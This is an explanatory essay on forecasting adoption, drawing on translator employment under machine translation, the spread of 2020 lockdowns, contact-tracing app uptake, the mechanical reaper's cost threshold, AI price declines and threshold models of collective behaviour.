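The 2018 figure comes from a study by the Bureau's Michael Handel, which *AI Hasn’t Been So Bad for Jobs* summarises. Slator reports 78,300 jobs in 2023, and the count was 75,300 in 2024 and 73,900 in 2025.

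The Bureau expected less than half the growth that occurred between 2008 and 2018. Translation Times' *Translation and Interpretation* (2009) had welcomed a similar projection of 24% for 2006–16. Shortly before growth slowed, the Bureau became more optimistic and projected 46% for 2012–22, according to Splinter's *Why translation is the fastest-growing career in the country*. Slides from the American Translators Association show that the Bureau still projected 24% for 2020–30, although neural translation had been in wide use for several years. It projected only 2% for 2024–34, and by then employment was already falling.

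Employment of translators and interpreters could grow while machine translation improved because the technology did not simply replace them. In an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel notes that when automation makes a service cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that employment rises. The translation industry seems to have benefited in this way from cheap post-edited work. The Bureau also expected more work for sign language interpreters as deaf people made more video calls, which machine translation of text would not affect. Total employment could therefore rise even if written translation declined.

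Many observers took the continued growth as a sign that translators were safe. Michigan Public (2024) reported that people in the industry had speculated about AI replacing them since 2006, but mass job losses had still not come, even though translation between major languages had been very good for some time. Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) said that translation apps had not reduced job postings for language professionals. But the OECD study that used Lightcast's data, *Not lost in translation*, covered vacancies from 2015 to 2019, so it could not show how employers would respond to ChatGPT, which had been out for five months when Lightcast made its announcement.

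Machine translation can also reduce hiring without causing job losses. In 2025 Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. Because these markets might differ in other ways, the researchers also used an instrumental variable, meaning an outside influence on the use of Google Translate that should affect translators' jobs only through that use. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. Frey estimates that about 28,000 more new jobs for translators and interpreters would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023.

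That estimate may be too high. The Bureau counted 78,300 jobs in 2023, so the estimate implies that there would have been about 106,000 without machine translation, 82% more than in 2010. The Bureau's projection for 2010–20, extended to 2023 at the same annual rate, gives only about 92,000. But the Bureau greatly underestimated growth between 2008 and 2018, so its projection is not a reliable guide to what would have happened.

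In 2026, the Financial Times also dated the change to about 2010, when growth in the number of American translators and interpreters "slowed to a crawl" and their relative pay began to fall. The Bureau's totals show a later slowdown, with employment still rising from 58,400 in 2010 to 68,200 in 2016. The difference may be partly because the newspaper's data cover only employees, while the Bureau's totals include the self-employed. Both sources show a recent decline. Translators and interpreters' share of all American employment is almost 20% below its peak, and their typical wage is now consistently below the economy-wide average.

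The Bureau of Labor Statistics has hardly changed its explanation of its projections. Its 2010–20 edition stated that computers could not yet produce work comparable to a human translator's. The 2025–35 edition of *Interpreters and Translators* makes the same point but adds "in most cases", and it projects growth of 2% instead of 42%. Even if the statement was true both times, it was a poor guide to employment. A client who needs only the gist can stop hiring translators long before a machine matches them, and an agency that switches to post-editing may need fewer translator hours per page.

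## Why did pandemic policies spread faster than planners expected?

In early 2020, governments around the world closed schools and workplaces and ordered people to stay at home, although pandemic plans had treated such measures as last resorts or left them out. Four kinds of measure each spread to about 80% of OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, within two weeks that March. Governments seem to have influenced one another, but the fast-growing danger they all faced could have produced much of the same pattern.

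### What the plans said

In 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) published *Non-pharmaceutical public health measures for mitigating the risk and impact*, which makes 18 recommendations for slowing an influenza pandemic without drugs or vaccines. Some depend on how severe the pandemic is. The table gives WHO's advice on measures that many governments adopted the following year.

| Measure | WHO's advice for an influenza pandemic |
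|---|---|
| School closures | Consider in a severe pandemic |
| Workplace closures | A last step, only in an extraordinarily severe pandemic |
| Limits on travel within a country | Only early in an extraordinarily severe pandemic, for a limited time |
| Contact tracing | Not recommended in general |
| Home quarantine of people exposed to the virus | Not recommended |
| Border closures | Generally not recommended |

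WHO rated the evidence on every measure in the table as very low quality. It made no recommendation about ordering healthy people with no known exposure to stay at home.

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, Britain's 2011 pandemic plan assumed that a new influenza virus would almost certainly spread whatever the government did. It allowed for half the population falling ill and 2.5% of those dying, or about 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on as normal and rely on "voluntary compliance with national advice". The plan reserved legal compulsion for extreme circumstances and did not mention suppression, meaning measures strong enough to make infections fall.

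George Osborne, Britain's finance minister from 2010 to 2016, told the inquiry that, as far as he knew, no Western finance ministry had planned for a whole population staying at home for months. He said nobody had thought such a policy possible until China adopted it.

At least some planners had considered lockdowns before the pandemic. Thomas House, a statistician at the University of Manchester, told the Science Media Centre that the United States had a proposal for what people would now call lockdown during George W. Bush's presidency, and that Barack Obama's administration shelved it. Planning documents are also weak evidence of what planners expected, because a planner could advise against closing borders while expecting frightened governments to close them anyway.

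### February and March 2020

China began confining people in Wuhan and nearby cities on 23 January. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London who advised the British government, recalls in *Third Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) that he at first doubted the measures would stop the epidemic growing. By the third week of February, Chinese case figures had removed that doubt. When northern Italy adopted similar measures in late February, he became convinced that Britain could too.

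On 1 March, Ferguson's colleague Steven Riley sent him a paper arguing for containment. It projected 464,000 British deaths with no intervention, 339,000 with moderate measures and some spontaneous caution, and 148 with immediate and lasting containment. Ferguson replied that policymakers knew strict measures might work but were reluctant to accept the upheaval. A week later, he objected that a revised version of the paper did not explain how Britain could go 18 months without infections growing.

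The British government's position changed within two weeks. On 13 March, senior health service staff told the government's scientific advisers that hospitals would be overwhelmed many times over under any of the milder options they had discussed. By then it was clear that Britain had several times as many cases as officials had thought, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. The government advised people to keep their distance on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March.

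Italy had locked down nationwide by 11 March, followed by France on 17 March and Germany on 23 March. *To lockdown or not to lockdown* reports over 12,000 confirmed cases in Italy, almost 8,000 in France and about 29,000 in Germany on those dates. The three governments therefore locked down at different numbers of confirmed cases, although differences in testing make the counts hard to compare.

### Did governments follow their neighbours?

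*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) tests whether governments responded to local conditions or to one another. It uses daily records for 36 OECD countries from 15 January to 30 March 2020. The main analysis covers five nationwide policies: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement within the country and running public information campaigns.

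Their model estimates the rate at which countries without a policy adopt it, counting time from each country's first confirmed case. The rate was 32% higher for each additional country in the same region that had already adopted the policy (95% confidence interval: 13% to 54%). Taken literally, five earlier adopters in a region would make the rate about four times as high as with none (1.32⁵ ≈ 4).

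Local deaths were a poor predictor of when countries adopted policies. Adoption appeared slower where more people had died, but the estimate was very imprecise, and using confirmed cases instead of deaths did not change the main results. Densely populated countries acted sooner, while countries with more hospital beds or stronger electoral democracy acted later. Stronger democracies were also more sensitive to what their neighbours did.

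The evidence that governments copied their neighbours is weaker than it may seem. Neighbouring countries share travellers and infections as well as ideas, so the number of earlier adopters nearby may partly measure how close the danger was. Deaths also lag infections by weeks, so they will look unimportant in the data if governments act before many people have died.

The number of earlier adopters rose during March, along with everything else that was alarming governments. Sebhatu and colleagues tried to account for this by adding WHO's 11 March pandemic declaration to their model. The main results did not change, but the declaration was so closely correlated with several of their other measures that they left it out of the main analysis.

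### Copying or a common danger?

Ferguson's recollections support the idea that governments copied one another. He told The Times in December 2020 that British advisers had assumed they could not get away with a Chinese-style lockdown in Europe, "and then Italy did it. And we realised we could" (quoted in UnHerd, 2020). The advisers' threshold for adoption depended on what other countries did, as in the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, but it also mattered which country had acted. They changed their minds about feasibility after Italy, a European democracy, locked down, but not after China, a one-party state, did.

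Concern about what other countries were doing could also delay a decision. In *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, Pym reports that the inquiry found that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containing the virus.

Ferguson was an adviser, not a minister, and gave the interview nine months after the events. In the witness statement, he says he still saw little appetite for strict measures on 1 March, after northern Italy had acted, and he attributes the later change in policy largely to the government's acceptance that hospitals would otherwise be overwhelmed. Italy's example may have made a lockdown seem possible without making it seem necessary.

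A shared danger could lead governments to adopt policies at nearly the same time even if they ignored one another. Suppose infections double every three days in every country, and each government acts when infections per person reach its own threshold. Infections would rise about 25-fold in two weeks, so all the governments would act within about two weeks of one another even if the most tolerant accepted 25 times as many infections per person as the least tolerant. The price of LED lighting, at its long-run rate of decline, took about 14 years to fall by the same factor.

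Governments also had access to the same research. On 16 March Ferguson's team published a report projecting about 510,000 British deaths if nobody did anything to slow the virus. *Neil Ferguson* (Cowley, 2020) describes a widespread belief that the report panicked the government into changing its strategy. But the report cannot explain Italy's lockdown, which came five days earlier. Riley's paper had projected almost as many British deaths two weeks before, with little apparent effect on policy.

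Policies missing from national plans offer one way to separate the two explanations. *The value conflict between freedom and security* points out that national pandemic plans included school closures but not border closures, so a government could close schools without copying anyone. According to *Citizenship, Migration and Mobility in a Pandemic (CMMP)*, almost all EU countries closed their borders to non-essential travel in the second half of March. Rules on movement within countries varied more. Hungary, Estonia and Lithuania closed their borders but let people move freely at home, while France, Italy and Spain initially did the reverse.

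The similar border policies suggest that governments influenced one another, but not necessarily through imitation. A country loses less by closing its borders once its neighbours have closed theirs.

The order in which countries acted could provide another test of whether they copied each other. Countries reacting to the same report or declaration should have acted soon after it, whatever their neighbours were doing, whereas a government that was copying should have responded to a neighbour's policy even when that neighbour's outbreak was no worse than others. *Deep reinforcement learning approaches for global public health strategies for COVID-19 pandemic* reports that some countries introduced restrictions before their first confirmed case, although full lockdowns always came later. Those early restrictions could reflect either copying or caution about outbreaks abroad, since no local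 infections had been confirmed.

A stronger test would take pairs of countries with similar outbreaks, where only one locked down, and compare what their neighbours did next.

### Forecasts of cases and compliance

British advisers underestimated how many people were already infected. If infections double every three days and the true number is four times the estimate, a forecast will put the date when hospitals fill up, and ministers therefore have to act, six days too late. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, later said scientists had been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections, BBC News reported.

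Experts also substantially underestimated the pandemic in a survey from April 2020. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople for four numerical predictions about the effects of COVID-19 by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 2021). The experts were still more accurate, and better at judging their own uncertainty, than even the most numerate quarter of the laypeople.

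People forecast better over short periods. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes two comparisons of short-term COVID-19 forecasts, one in Germany and Poland and one in the United Kingdom. In both, people tended to predict cases better than models did, but the models' combined forecast was better for deaths.

Some projections of deaths were too high. The final version of Riley's paper, dated 10 March, assumed that the share of infected people who died would rise from 1% to 5% once demand exceeded hospital capacity. Ferguson notes that deaths did not reach the level this implied even where hospitals were overwhelmed. Bulgaria had the highest excess mortality of any country in the first two years of the pandemic, at about 1% of its population.

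The projection of 510,000 deaths is harder to judge because it was for a Britain that took no action. UnHerd compared it with Manaus, a Brazilian city that had few restrictions. The report's assumptions would imply about 16,000 deaths there, whereas the authorities had recorded 3,297 by late December 2020. But those assumptions were for Britain, where the population is much older.

There is less evidence about forecasts of compliance. According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, Whitty and Vallance advised until 14 and 15 March that restrictions should wait until infections were closer to their peak, because the public might tire of them. The inquiry later found that the government's "Stay At Home" messages had helped persuade people to follow the rules of the first lockdown. But good compliance at the start does not show that the advisers were wrong, because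 they were worried about people tiring over time.

### Did contact-tracing apps need 60% uptake?

Contact-tracing apps warn people who have been near someone who later tests positive. In 2020 many people said such an app would work only if 60% of the population used it. The figure came from researchers at Oxford University, who simulated an epidemic in a city of a million people. In their model, the app could stop the epidemic if about 56% of the population, or 80% of smartphone owners, used it. They also found that lower uptake would still reduce infections, but that finding received much less attention.

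A simpler calculation shows how both results can be true. An app covers a contact only if both people use it, so if a randomly distributed share u of the population uses it, it covers u² of contacts. Suppose each infected person would infect 1.4 others without the app, and the app prevents 80% of infections between covered contacts. Each infected person then infects 1.4 × (1 − 0.8u²) others.

| Uptake | Contacts covered | People infected by each case | New infections after ten rounds, compared with no app |
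|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2% | 1.37 | 17% fewer |
| 30% | 9% | 1.30 | 53% fewer |
| 45% | 20% | 1.17 | 83% fewer |
| 60% | 36% | just under 1 | 97% fewer |

The epidemic stops growing at about 60% uptake, but the app is useful well below that. At 30%, it prevents only a small share of infections in each round, but the effect grows because each prevented infection would have led to others.

England and Wales launched an app in September 2020. Wymant and colleagues (2021) found that about 28% of the population used it regularly, and they estimated its effect up to the end of December in two ways. *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions* gives their results:

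| Method | Cases prevented | Deaths prevented | Fall in cases per extra percentage point of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model based on the app's notifications | 284,000 (108,000–450,000) | 4,200 (1,600–6,600) | 0.8% |
| Statistical comparison of local areas | 594,000 (317,000–914,000) | 8,700 (4,700–13,500) | 2.3% |

The statistical estimate may be too high if people in areas with more app users were also more careful in other ways. But even the low end of the lower range is more than 100,000 cases in about three months. The benefit was much smaller in Canada, where *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* estimates that the country's app prevented at most 10,894 infections and 101 deaths between March and July 2021 in the six provinces that used it most.

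The 60% figure was therefore roughly the uptake at which an app might stop an epidemic, but people misread it as the minimum for any benefit. This mistake could have reduced uptake, since someone who expects too few others to join has little reason to install the app. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App* reports that uptake in England and Wales was lower than expected, but it also describes false alerts and compatibility problems that could have put people off.

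### How emergency policies differ from products

In the falling-price example, the price fell below different buyers' limits over many years. In March 2020, infections probably passed many governments' limits within the same two weeks, which left little time to learn from early adopters. Such fast growth also made the exact limits less important to a forecaster. Misjudging a limit by a factor of four changes the predicted date by six days if infections double every three days, but by about six years if a price falls by 20% a year.

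A lockdown also takes far fewer decisions to spread than a new product does. One government can impose it on a whole country overnight, while smartphones spread through hundreds of millions of separate purchases.

Governments can reverse such policies almost as quickly as they adopt them. England lifted most of its restrictions on 4 July 2020 and began a second national lockdown on 5 November. Wales imposed a two-week lockdown in October, while Scotland used local restrictions that autumn and avoided a nationwide lockdown. A curve showing the share of countries that had ever locked down would show none of this, as in the hula hoop example.

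Although school closures spread rapidly in 2020, WHO (2026) suggests considering coordinated closures for influenza only when an epidemic or pandemic is of high or extraordinary severity, and it still rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

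## Can a cost threshold be located in advance?

Cost thresholds can be easier to find than the number of infections each government would tolerate, which nobody could have measured before March 2020. When a machine replaces paid labour, anyone who knows its price and the local wage can estimate who should buy it. Paul David did this in the 1960s for the mechanical reaper, and later historians argued over what he had left out.

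### The smallest farm that could use a reaper

Obed Hussey patented a reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick patented another in 1834, but American farmers bought few of them until the mid-1850s. *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016) explains that historians had usually attributed the later rise in sales to the Crimean War, which limited Russian grain exports and raised the price of wheat. David argued instead that most American farms had been too small.

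A reaper had to save enough in harvest wages to cover its yearly cost. Suppose it costs P, and wear and interest together cost the farmer a fraction c of that price each year. If it saves h days of labour per acre and a day's labour costs w, its savings on A acres of grain are whA. Buying the reaper pays when whA is greater than cP, or

A > cP / (wh)

The right-hand side is the threshold acreage. If a $120 reaper costs 20% of its price each year and saves 0.6 days of labor per acre at a wage of $1 a day, the threshold is 24/0.6, or 40 acres. If the wage rises to $1.25, the threshold falls to 32 acres, even though the reaper's price and performance haven't changed.

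David put the threshold at about 46 acres of grain in 1849–53, when the average farm had about 25. By 1854–57 the threshold had fallen to about 35 acres and the average had risen to about 30. Railway building had increased the demand for workers in the Midwest, which made labour more expensive relative to reapers. Grain growing was also moving to the larger farms there.

In both periods the average farm was below the threshold, so comparing averages can't explain how many farmers bought reapers. A forecaster also needs to know how farm sizes varied. Suppose grain acreages followed a log-normal distribution, like the price limits in the falling-price example, with a log standard deviation of 0.6. About 9% of farms would have been above the threshold in the first period and 29% in the second. The lower threshold alone would have raised the share to 19%, and the larger farms alone to 16%.

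Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, estimated the number of reapers in Ontario from a full distribution of farm sizes, and the estimates followed the actual path of adoption. They also showed what Pomfret calls a "critical region", where changes in wages or farm size that had previously made little difference began to bring in many more buyers.

David had considered wages and machine prices the most important influence. Pomfret found that they mattered less than improvements in the reaper's design and growth in farm size. One such improvement was a reaper that raked the cut grain by itself and needed only one worker, where earlier types had needed two. A forecaster in 1850 could have looked into farm sizes and wages, but would have had to guess how much the machine would improve.

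### Neighbours who shared a machine

In the 1970s the economist Alan Olmstead objected that David had assumed each farmer bought a reaper alone. Farmers often shared them, so Olmstead argued that the calculation should include all the grain a machine would cut on every farm that used it. If two equal farms share a reaper, David's first threshold falls from 46 acres to 23 per farm. According to Pomfret, one reaper could cut about 110 acres in a season, enough for four average-sized farms.

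Later evidence supported the objection. In *Beyond the Threshold*, Olmstead and Rhode (1995) found that surprisingly many early buyers had small farms, and that local markets and cooperative arrangements for reaping had helped the machine spread quickly. Pomfret had earlier considered the same problem for Ontario and found no evidence that invalidated the model there, so sharing may have mattered more in some places than others.

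Olmstead also criticised David for assuming that the reaper had hardly improved between 1833 and the 1870s. McCormick sold his first two reapers in 1840 and later admitted that they were not very useful, and some farmers complained that Hussey's reaper clogged in damp grain. In 1859, McCormick and his brothers sold more than 5,000 reapers. Some of the early delay therefore came from machines that did not work well enough to save the expected wages. This would have put the true threshold above David's figure, while sharing reapers would have put it below.

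### When will the cost get there?

Forecasting adoption from cost requires two separate estimates: when the cost will reach a given level, and how many adopters that level will bring in. For the first, many forecasters use Wright's law, named after the engineer Theodore Wright, who described it for aircraft in 1936. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles:

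C(x) = C₁x^(−b)

Here x is the number of units made so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and each doubling of x cuts the unit cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%, so the cost halves after about three doublings.

A general form of Moore's law assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. This is simpler than Wright's law, which assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. The two forecasts are the same if cumulative output grows at a constant rate, but they differ if growth changes. If cost falls 20% per doubling, it falls 20% a year when cumulative output doubles every year, but only about 4% a year when it doubles every five years.

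Wright's law therefore makes the cost forecast depend on an adoption forecast, because the cost falls as people buy more. The lower cost then increases sales further. A product priced just above what a large group will pay could stay there for years because too few people buy it to bring the cost down. A subsidy can increase sales enough to lower the cost, as it did for solar panels.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both laws against experts' forecasts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They produced forecasts from several past years for six energy technologies and compared them with actual costs in 2019. Overall, the models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and their ranges were more likely to include those costs. But every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

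On this evidence, a forecaster who uses Wright's law will usually predict that a technology will reach a cost threshold later than it does, though the experts' predictions would be later still. The test covered only technologies with an observed cost in 2019, so it left out any that nobody built. When Meng and colleagues extended the forecasts to 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. Experts may therefore be too sure of their dates as well as less accurate.

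A new technology has no cost record to extend, so forecasters often have to rely on experts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a way to make better use of them. Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much customising it needed, which they can judge reliably. They then projected costs using the learning rates of technologies with similar ratings. For wind power and two kinds of solar power, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs, although a wide range can easily do so.

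Forecasters also have to decide whose output to count. Suppose a firm has sold 100 units of a new design, and the world's manufacturers have sold 10,000 units of all designs. Selling another 100 doubles the firm's output but raises the world total by only 1%. If the firm learns mostly from its own production, its costs will fall much faster than if it depends on experience worldwide. *The structure of technological learning* finds that such choices can substantially change cost forecasts for equipment that makes hydrogen from water, even with the same assumed learning rate.

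### How many buyers does a price bring in?

The second estimate is harder for consumer products, because buyers rarely compare the price with the wages a product would save. In Golder and Tellis's study of household durables, the price at take-off averaged 63% of the launch price. But take-off came so early that very few of the eventual buyers had bought by then.

In the falling-price example, the price drops to $256, 64% of its launch level, in year 2, when 3% of people have adopted. That is more than two and a half times what the median buyer will pay. A forecaster who took $256 as the mass-market price would predict widespread adoption about four years too early. The 63% average also leaves out products that never took off.

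The entry of new firms into a market may be a better sign than price that take-off is near. Woo and Magee cite a 2002 study by Agarwal and Bayus in which sales take-off was more closely linked to firm entry than to price cuts. Agarwal and Bayus reasoned that competing firms improve a product to stand out, and the better versions attract more buyers. Firms may also enter because they already expect sales to rise, in which case their entry would be a useful sign of take-off even if it didn't cause it.

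Another approach is to compare a new technology with the one it would replace. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, propose that adoption starts to accelerate at about the time the two offer the same performance per dollar. They compared music and video sent over the internet with CDs and DVDs sent by post, and concluded that both cases supported the idea, though the dates remained considerably uncertain.

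Their calculation also shows how easily a cost comparison can differ from what users pay. At $25 a month for 5 megabits per second, it gives about 227 uncompressed albums per dollar, assuming the connection runs day and night. A household that downloaded one album a day would have paid about 80 cents for each. The earlier case of legal music services shows that cheap transmission was not enough on its own.

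### Which vision tasks were worth automating?

For AI that replaces paid work, a forecaster can use David's method. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) takes a similar approach to computer vision, software that interprets images, comparing the wages a firm would save on a task with the cost of building and running a system to do it. At the prices of the time, automation was worthwhile for tasks that made up only 23% of the wages paid for work computer vision could do.

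One of their examples is a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save at most about $14,000 a year, less than the system would cost. Like a farm with 25 acres of wheat, the bakery is too small for the machine to pay for itself.

Since then, general-purpose AI models that can interpret photographs have become widely available, and developers charge for them by use. The bakery no longer has to pay for a system trained on its own ingredients. It and millions of other customers share the cost of developing a model, much as small farmers shared reapers. The 23% estimate is therefore out of date, but most of the remaining tasks may not be worth automating even now. The bakery would still need a camera, software that connects it to the model, and someone to deal with the mistakes.

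### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports findings by the research group Epoch AI on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmark tests in mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, lithium batteries became cheaper at about an eighteenth of that pace. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents.

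The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest at first, by 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. A forecaster who extended the initial rate for two years would expect a 5,600-fold fall, compared with about 170-fold at the average rate.

The rate at which costs fall also depends on the task. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) reports an average decline of 47% a quarter since 2023, but the cost fell 7- to 10-fold a year for game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics. Epoch AI had earlier found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another estimate, of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. A firm can't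 safely use the average to predict when a particular task will become affordable.

Other researchers measure the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that developers charge for, and find that it falls much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of a token from a model of fixed capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates a fall of about 70% a year over a longer period, giving more weight to heavily used models. The table shows how long a tenfold fall would take at each rate.

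| What is measured | Source | Fall per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score | Roodman and Bye | 92% | 11 months |
| Token price at fixed capability, 2024–26 | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 70% | 1.9 years |
| Token price at fixed capability, 2025–26 | Zhu | 40% | 4.5 years |
| Average token price paid, 2024–26 | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 17% | 12 years |
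| Token price of the same model over time | Zhu | 7% | 33 years |

These figures do not necessarily contradict each other. The first tracks the cheapest model for a fixed job, and a newer model may use fewer tokens as well as having a lower price per token. Zhu covers the whole market and also tried to measure the price per completed task. The data did not establish that this price fell, but they included only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so they could not be used to test Epoch AI's result.

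The average price paid fell much more slowly than the price at fixed capability, which implies that buyers took most of the gain as better models instead of lower prices. The right rate for a forecast depends on how the adopter will behave. The first row applies to a firm that has one unchanging task and switches whenever a cheaper model can do it, and the last row applies to a firm that stays with the same model.

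A model's price may even rise. Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek did the same with V4 Flash in August 2026, each after a promotional launch price had helped attract many users. Such changes are as hard to forecast as mobile operators' subsidies for early iPhones.

Zhu also found that prices fell in steps. Half of the fall at fixed capability came in February and September 2025, when developers released new models, and there was no clear fall between January and July 2026. Someone who used the average rate to predict when prices would reach a threshold could therefore be wrong by several months, even if the rate was correct.

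### What a cheaper model leaves unchanged

A firm that automates a task pays for more than the model. It has to connect the model to its own software and records, train staff and keep the system working. Someone may have to check the output, and the firm may have to compensate customers for mistakes. If these costs exceed the wages saved, automating the task loses money even if the model is free.

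David's formula can include them. Let F be the yearly cost of integration, and let a task cost H when a person does it. With AI, each task costs M for the model, K for checking and L for the average cost of mistakes. Automation pays when the number of tasks a year is greater than

F / (H − M − K − L)

Suppose integration costs $40,000 a year and, for each task, a person's work costs $20, checking costs $8 and mistakes cost $2. The model starts at $9 per task, and its price falls by a factor of 13 each year.

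| Year | Model cost per task | Saving per task | Tasks a year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9.00 | $1.00 | 40,000 |
| 1 | $0.69 | $9.31 | about 4,300 |
| 2 | $0.05 | $9.95 | about 4,020 |
| Free model | $0 | $10.00 | 4,000 |

The first year's fall in the model's price makes automation worthwhile for firms about a ninth as large as before. The same percentage fall in the second year makes almost no difference, because the model is already a tiny part of the cost. If checking cost $4 instead of $8 in year 2, the break-even number would fall to about 2,900. Halving the cost of integration would lower it to about 2,000.

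These other costs are unlikely to fall as quickly as the price of a model. Checking takes people's time, so its cost depends on wages. The cost of integration depends on the firm's own systems, which may be old or badly documented. The cost of a mistake depends on the damage it does, and a wrong dose or a faulty contract does just as much damage when the model is cheaper.

Epoch AI's 13-fold figure also holds performance constant. A firm that switches to a cheaper, equally good model will have just as many mistakes to find. It could spend the savings on a better model or on a second model to check the first. That might leave the firm with less checking to do, but its model costs would fall by less than 13-fold.

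High benchmark scores do not show how much checking a firm will need to do. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group tested six models on real tasks from its own work in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two that scored highest on its general index of AI capabilities. A firm could still save money with such a model if staff could correct its work quickly enough. To find out, the firm could give the model a sample of its own tasks and time the corrections, which would also show how much the model's price still matters.

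## Can network effects be modelled before take-off?

A reaper cuts the same amount of wheat however many other farmers own one, so David could estimate who should buy it from wages, prices and farm sizes. A telephone is useless to someone whose friends and customers don't have one. When people's decisions depend on one another, a forecaster can often work out what would allow a product to spread, but rarely when it will. Differences between populations can be too small for a survey to detect and still decide whether nearly everyone adopts or almost nobody does.

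### A riot that depends on one person

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the next, and eventually all 100 people riot.

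If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot ends after the first person breaks a window, because nobody else will join a single rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Newspapers would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The model follows a simple rule. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by round t. Then

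r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when r = F(r).

Evenly spaced thresholds are unusually fragile, but thresholds that follow a bell curve can also produce a sudden change in the outcome. Granovetter gives 100 people an average threshold of 25 and varies only the spread. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters grows gradually to about six. Just above that level, the number jumps to nearly 100. The table applies the rule to two crowds, one on either side of the jump.

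| Round | Rioters, standard deviation 12 | Rioters, standard deviation 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 15 | 4 | 14 |
| 19 | 4 | 100 |

After five rounds, the crowds differ by about two people. To tell them apart beforehand, a forecaster would have to measure the spread of thresholds to within about 4%. Knowing the average threshold would not help.

Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose thresholds in a large city are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculates that 37% of crowds will contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% will contain one such person but nobody who would follow. About half of all crowds will therefore produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd whose thresholds matched the city's distribution exactly. Two cities with identical populations could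 have very different histories of rioting, and their characteristics would not explain the difference.

### A telephone network that needs a fifth of its market

Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Labs, studied a similar problem in 1974, using a new video calling service as his main example. Schmalensee (2011) sets out a simple version of his model in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*. Each person has a valuation v, the most they would pay if everyone else subscribed, and valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a share n of the population subscribes, the service is worth vn to that person, who joins if vn is at least the price p.

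The last person to join has a valuation of 1 − n, because everyone with a higher valuation has already joined. For that person to be just willing to pay,

p = n(1 − n)

At a price of 0.16, this equation has two solutions, n = 0.2 and n = 0.8. The lower one is the critical mass, the level of adoption above which a network grows by itself and below which it shrinks. Growth stops at the higher one.

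Suppose the keenest 21% of people have joined. The service is then worth the price to 24%, and once they join, to 33%. The network grows to 51%, 69% and 77% in the following rounds and settles at 80%. If it starts with 19%, only 16% find the service worth paying for, and in the next round nobody does.

The right-hand side of the equation never exceeds 0.25, so no network can survive at a higher price. At a price just above 0.25, almost three quarters of people would pay if everyone subscribed. But the people with low valuations would leave, making the service less valuable to those who remained, and more would leave until nobody was left.

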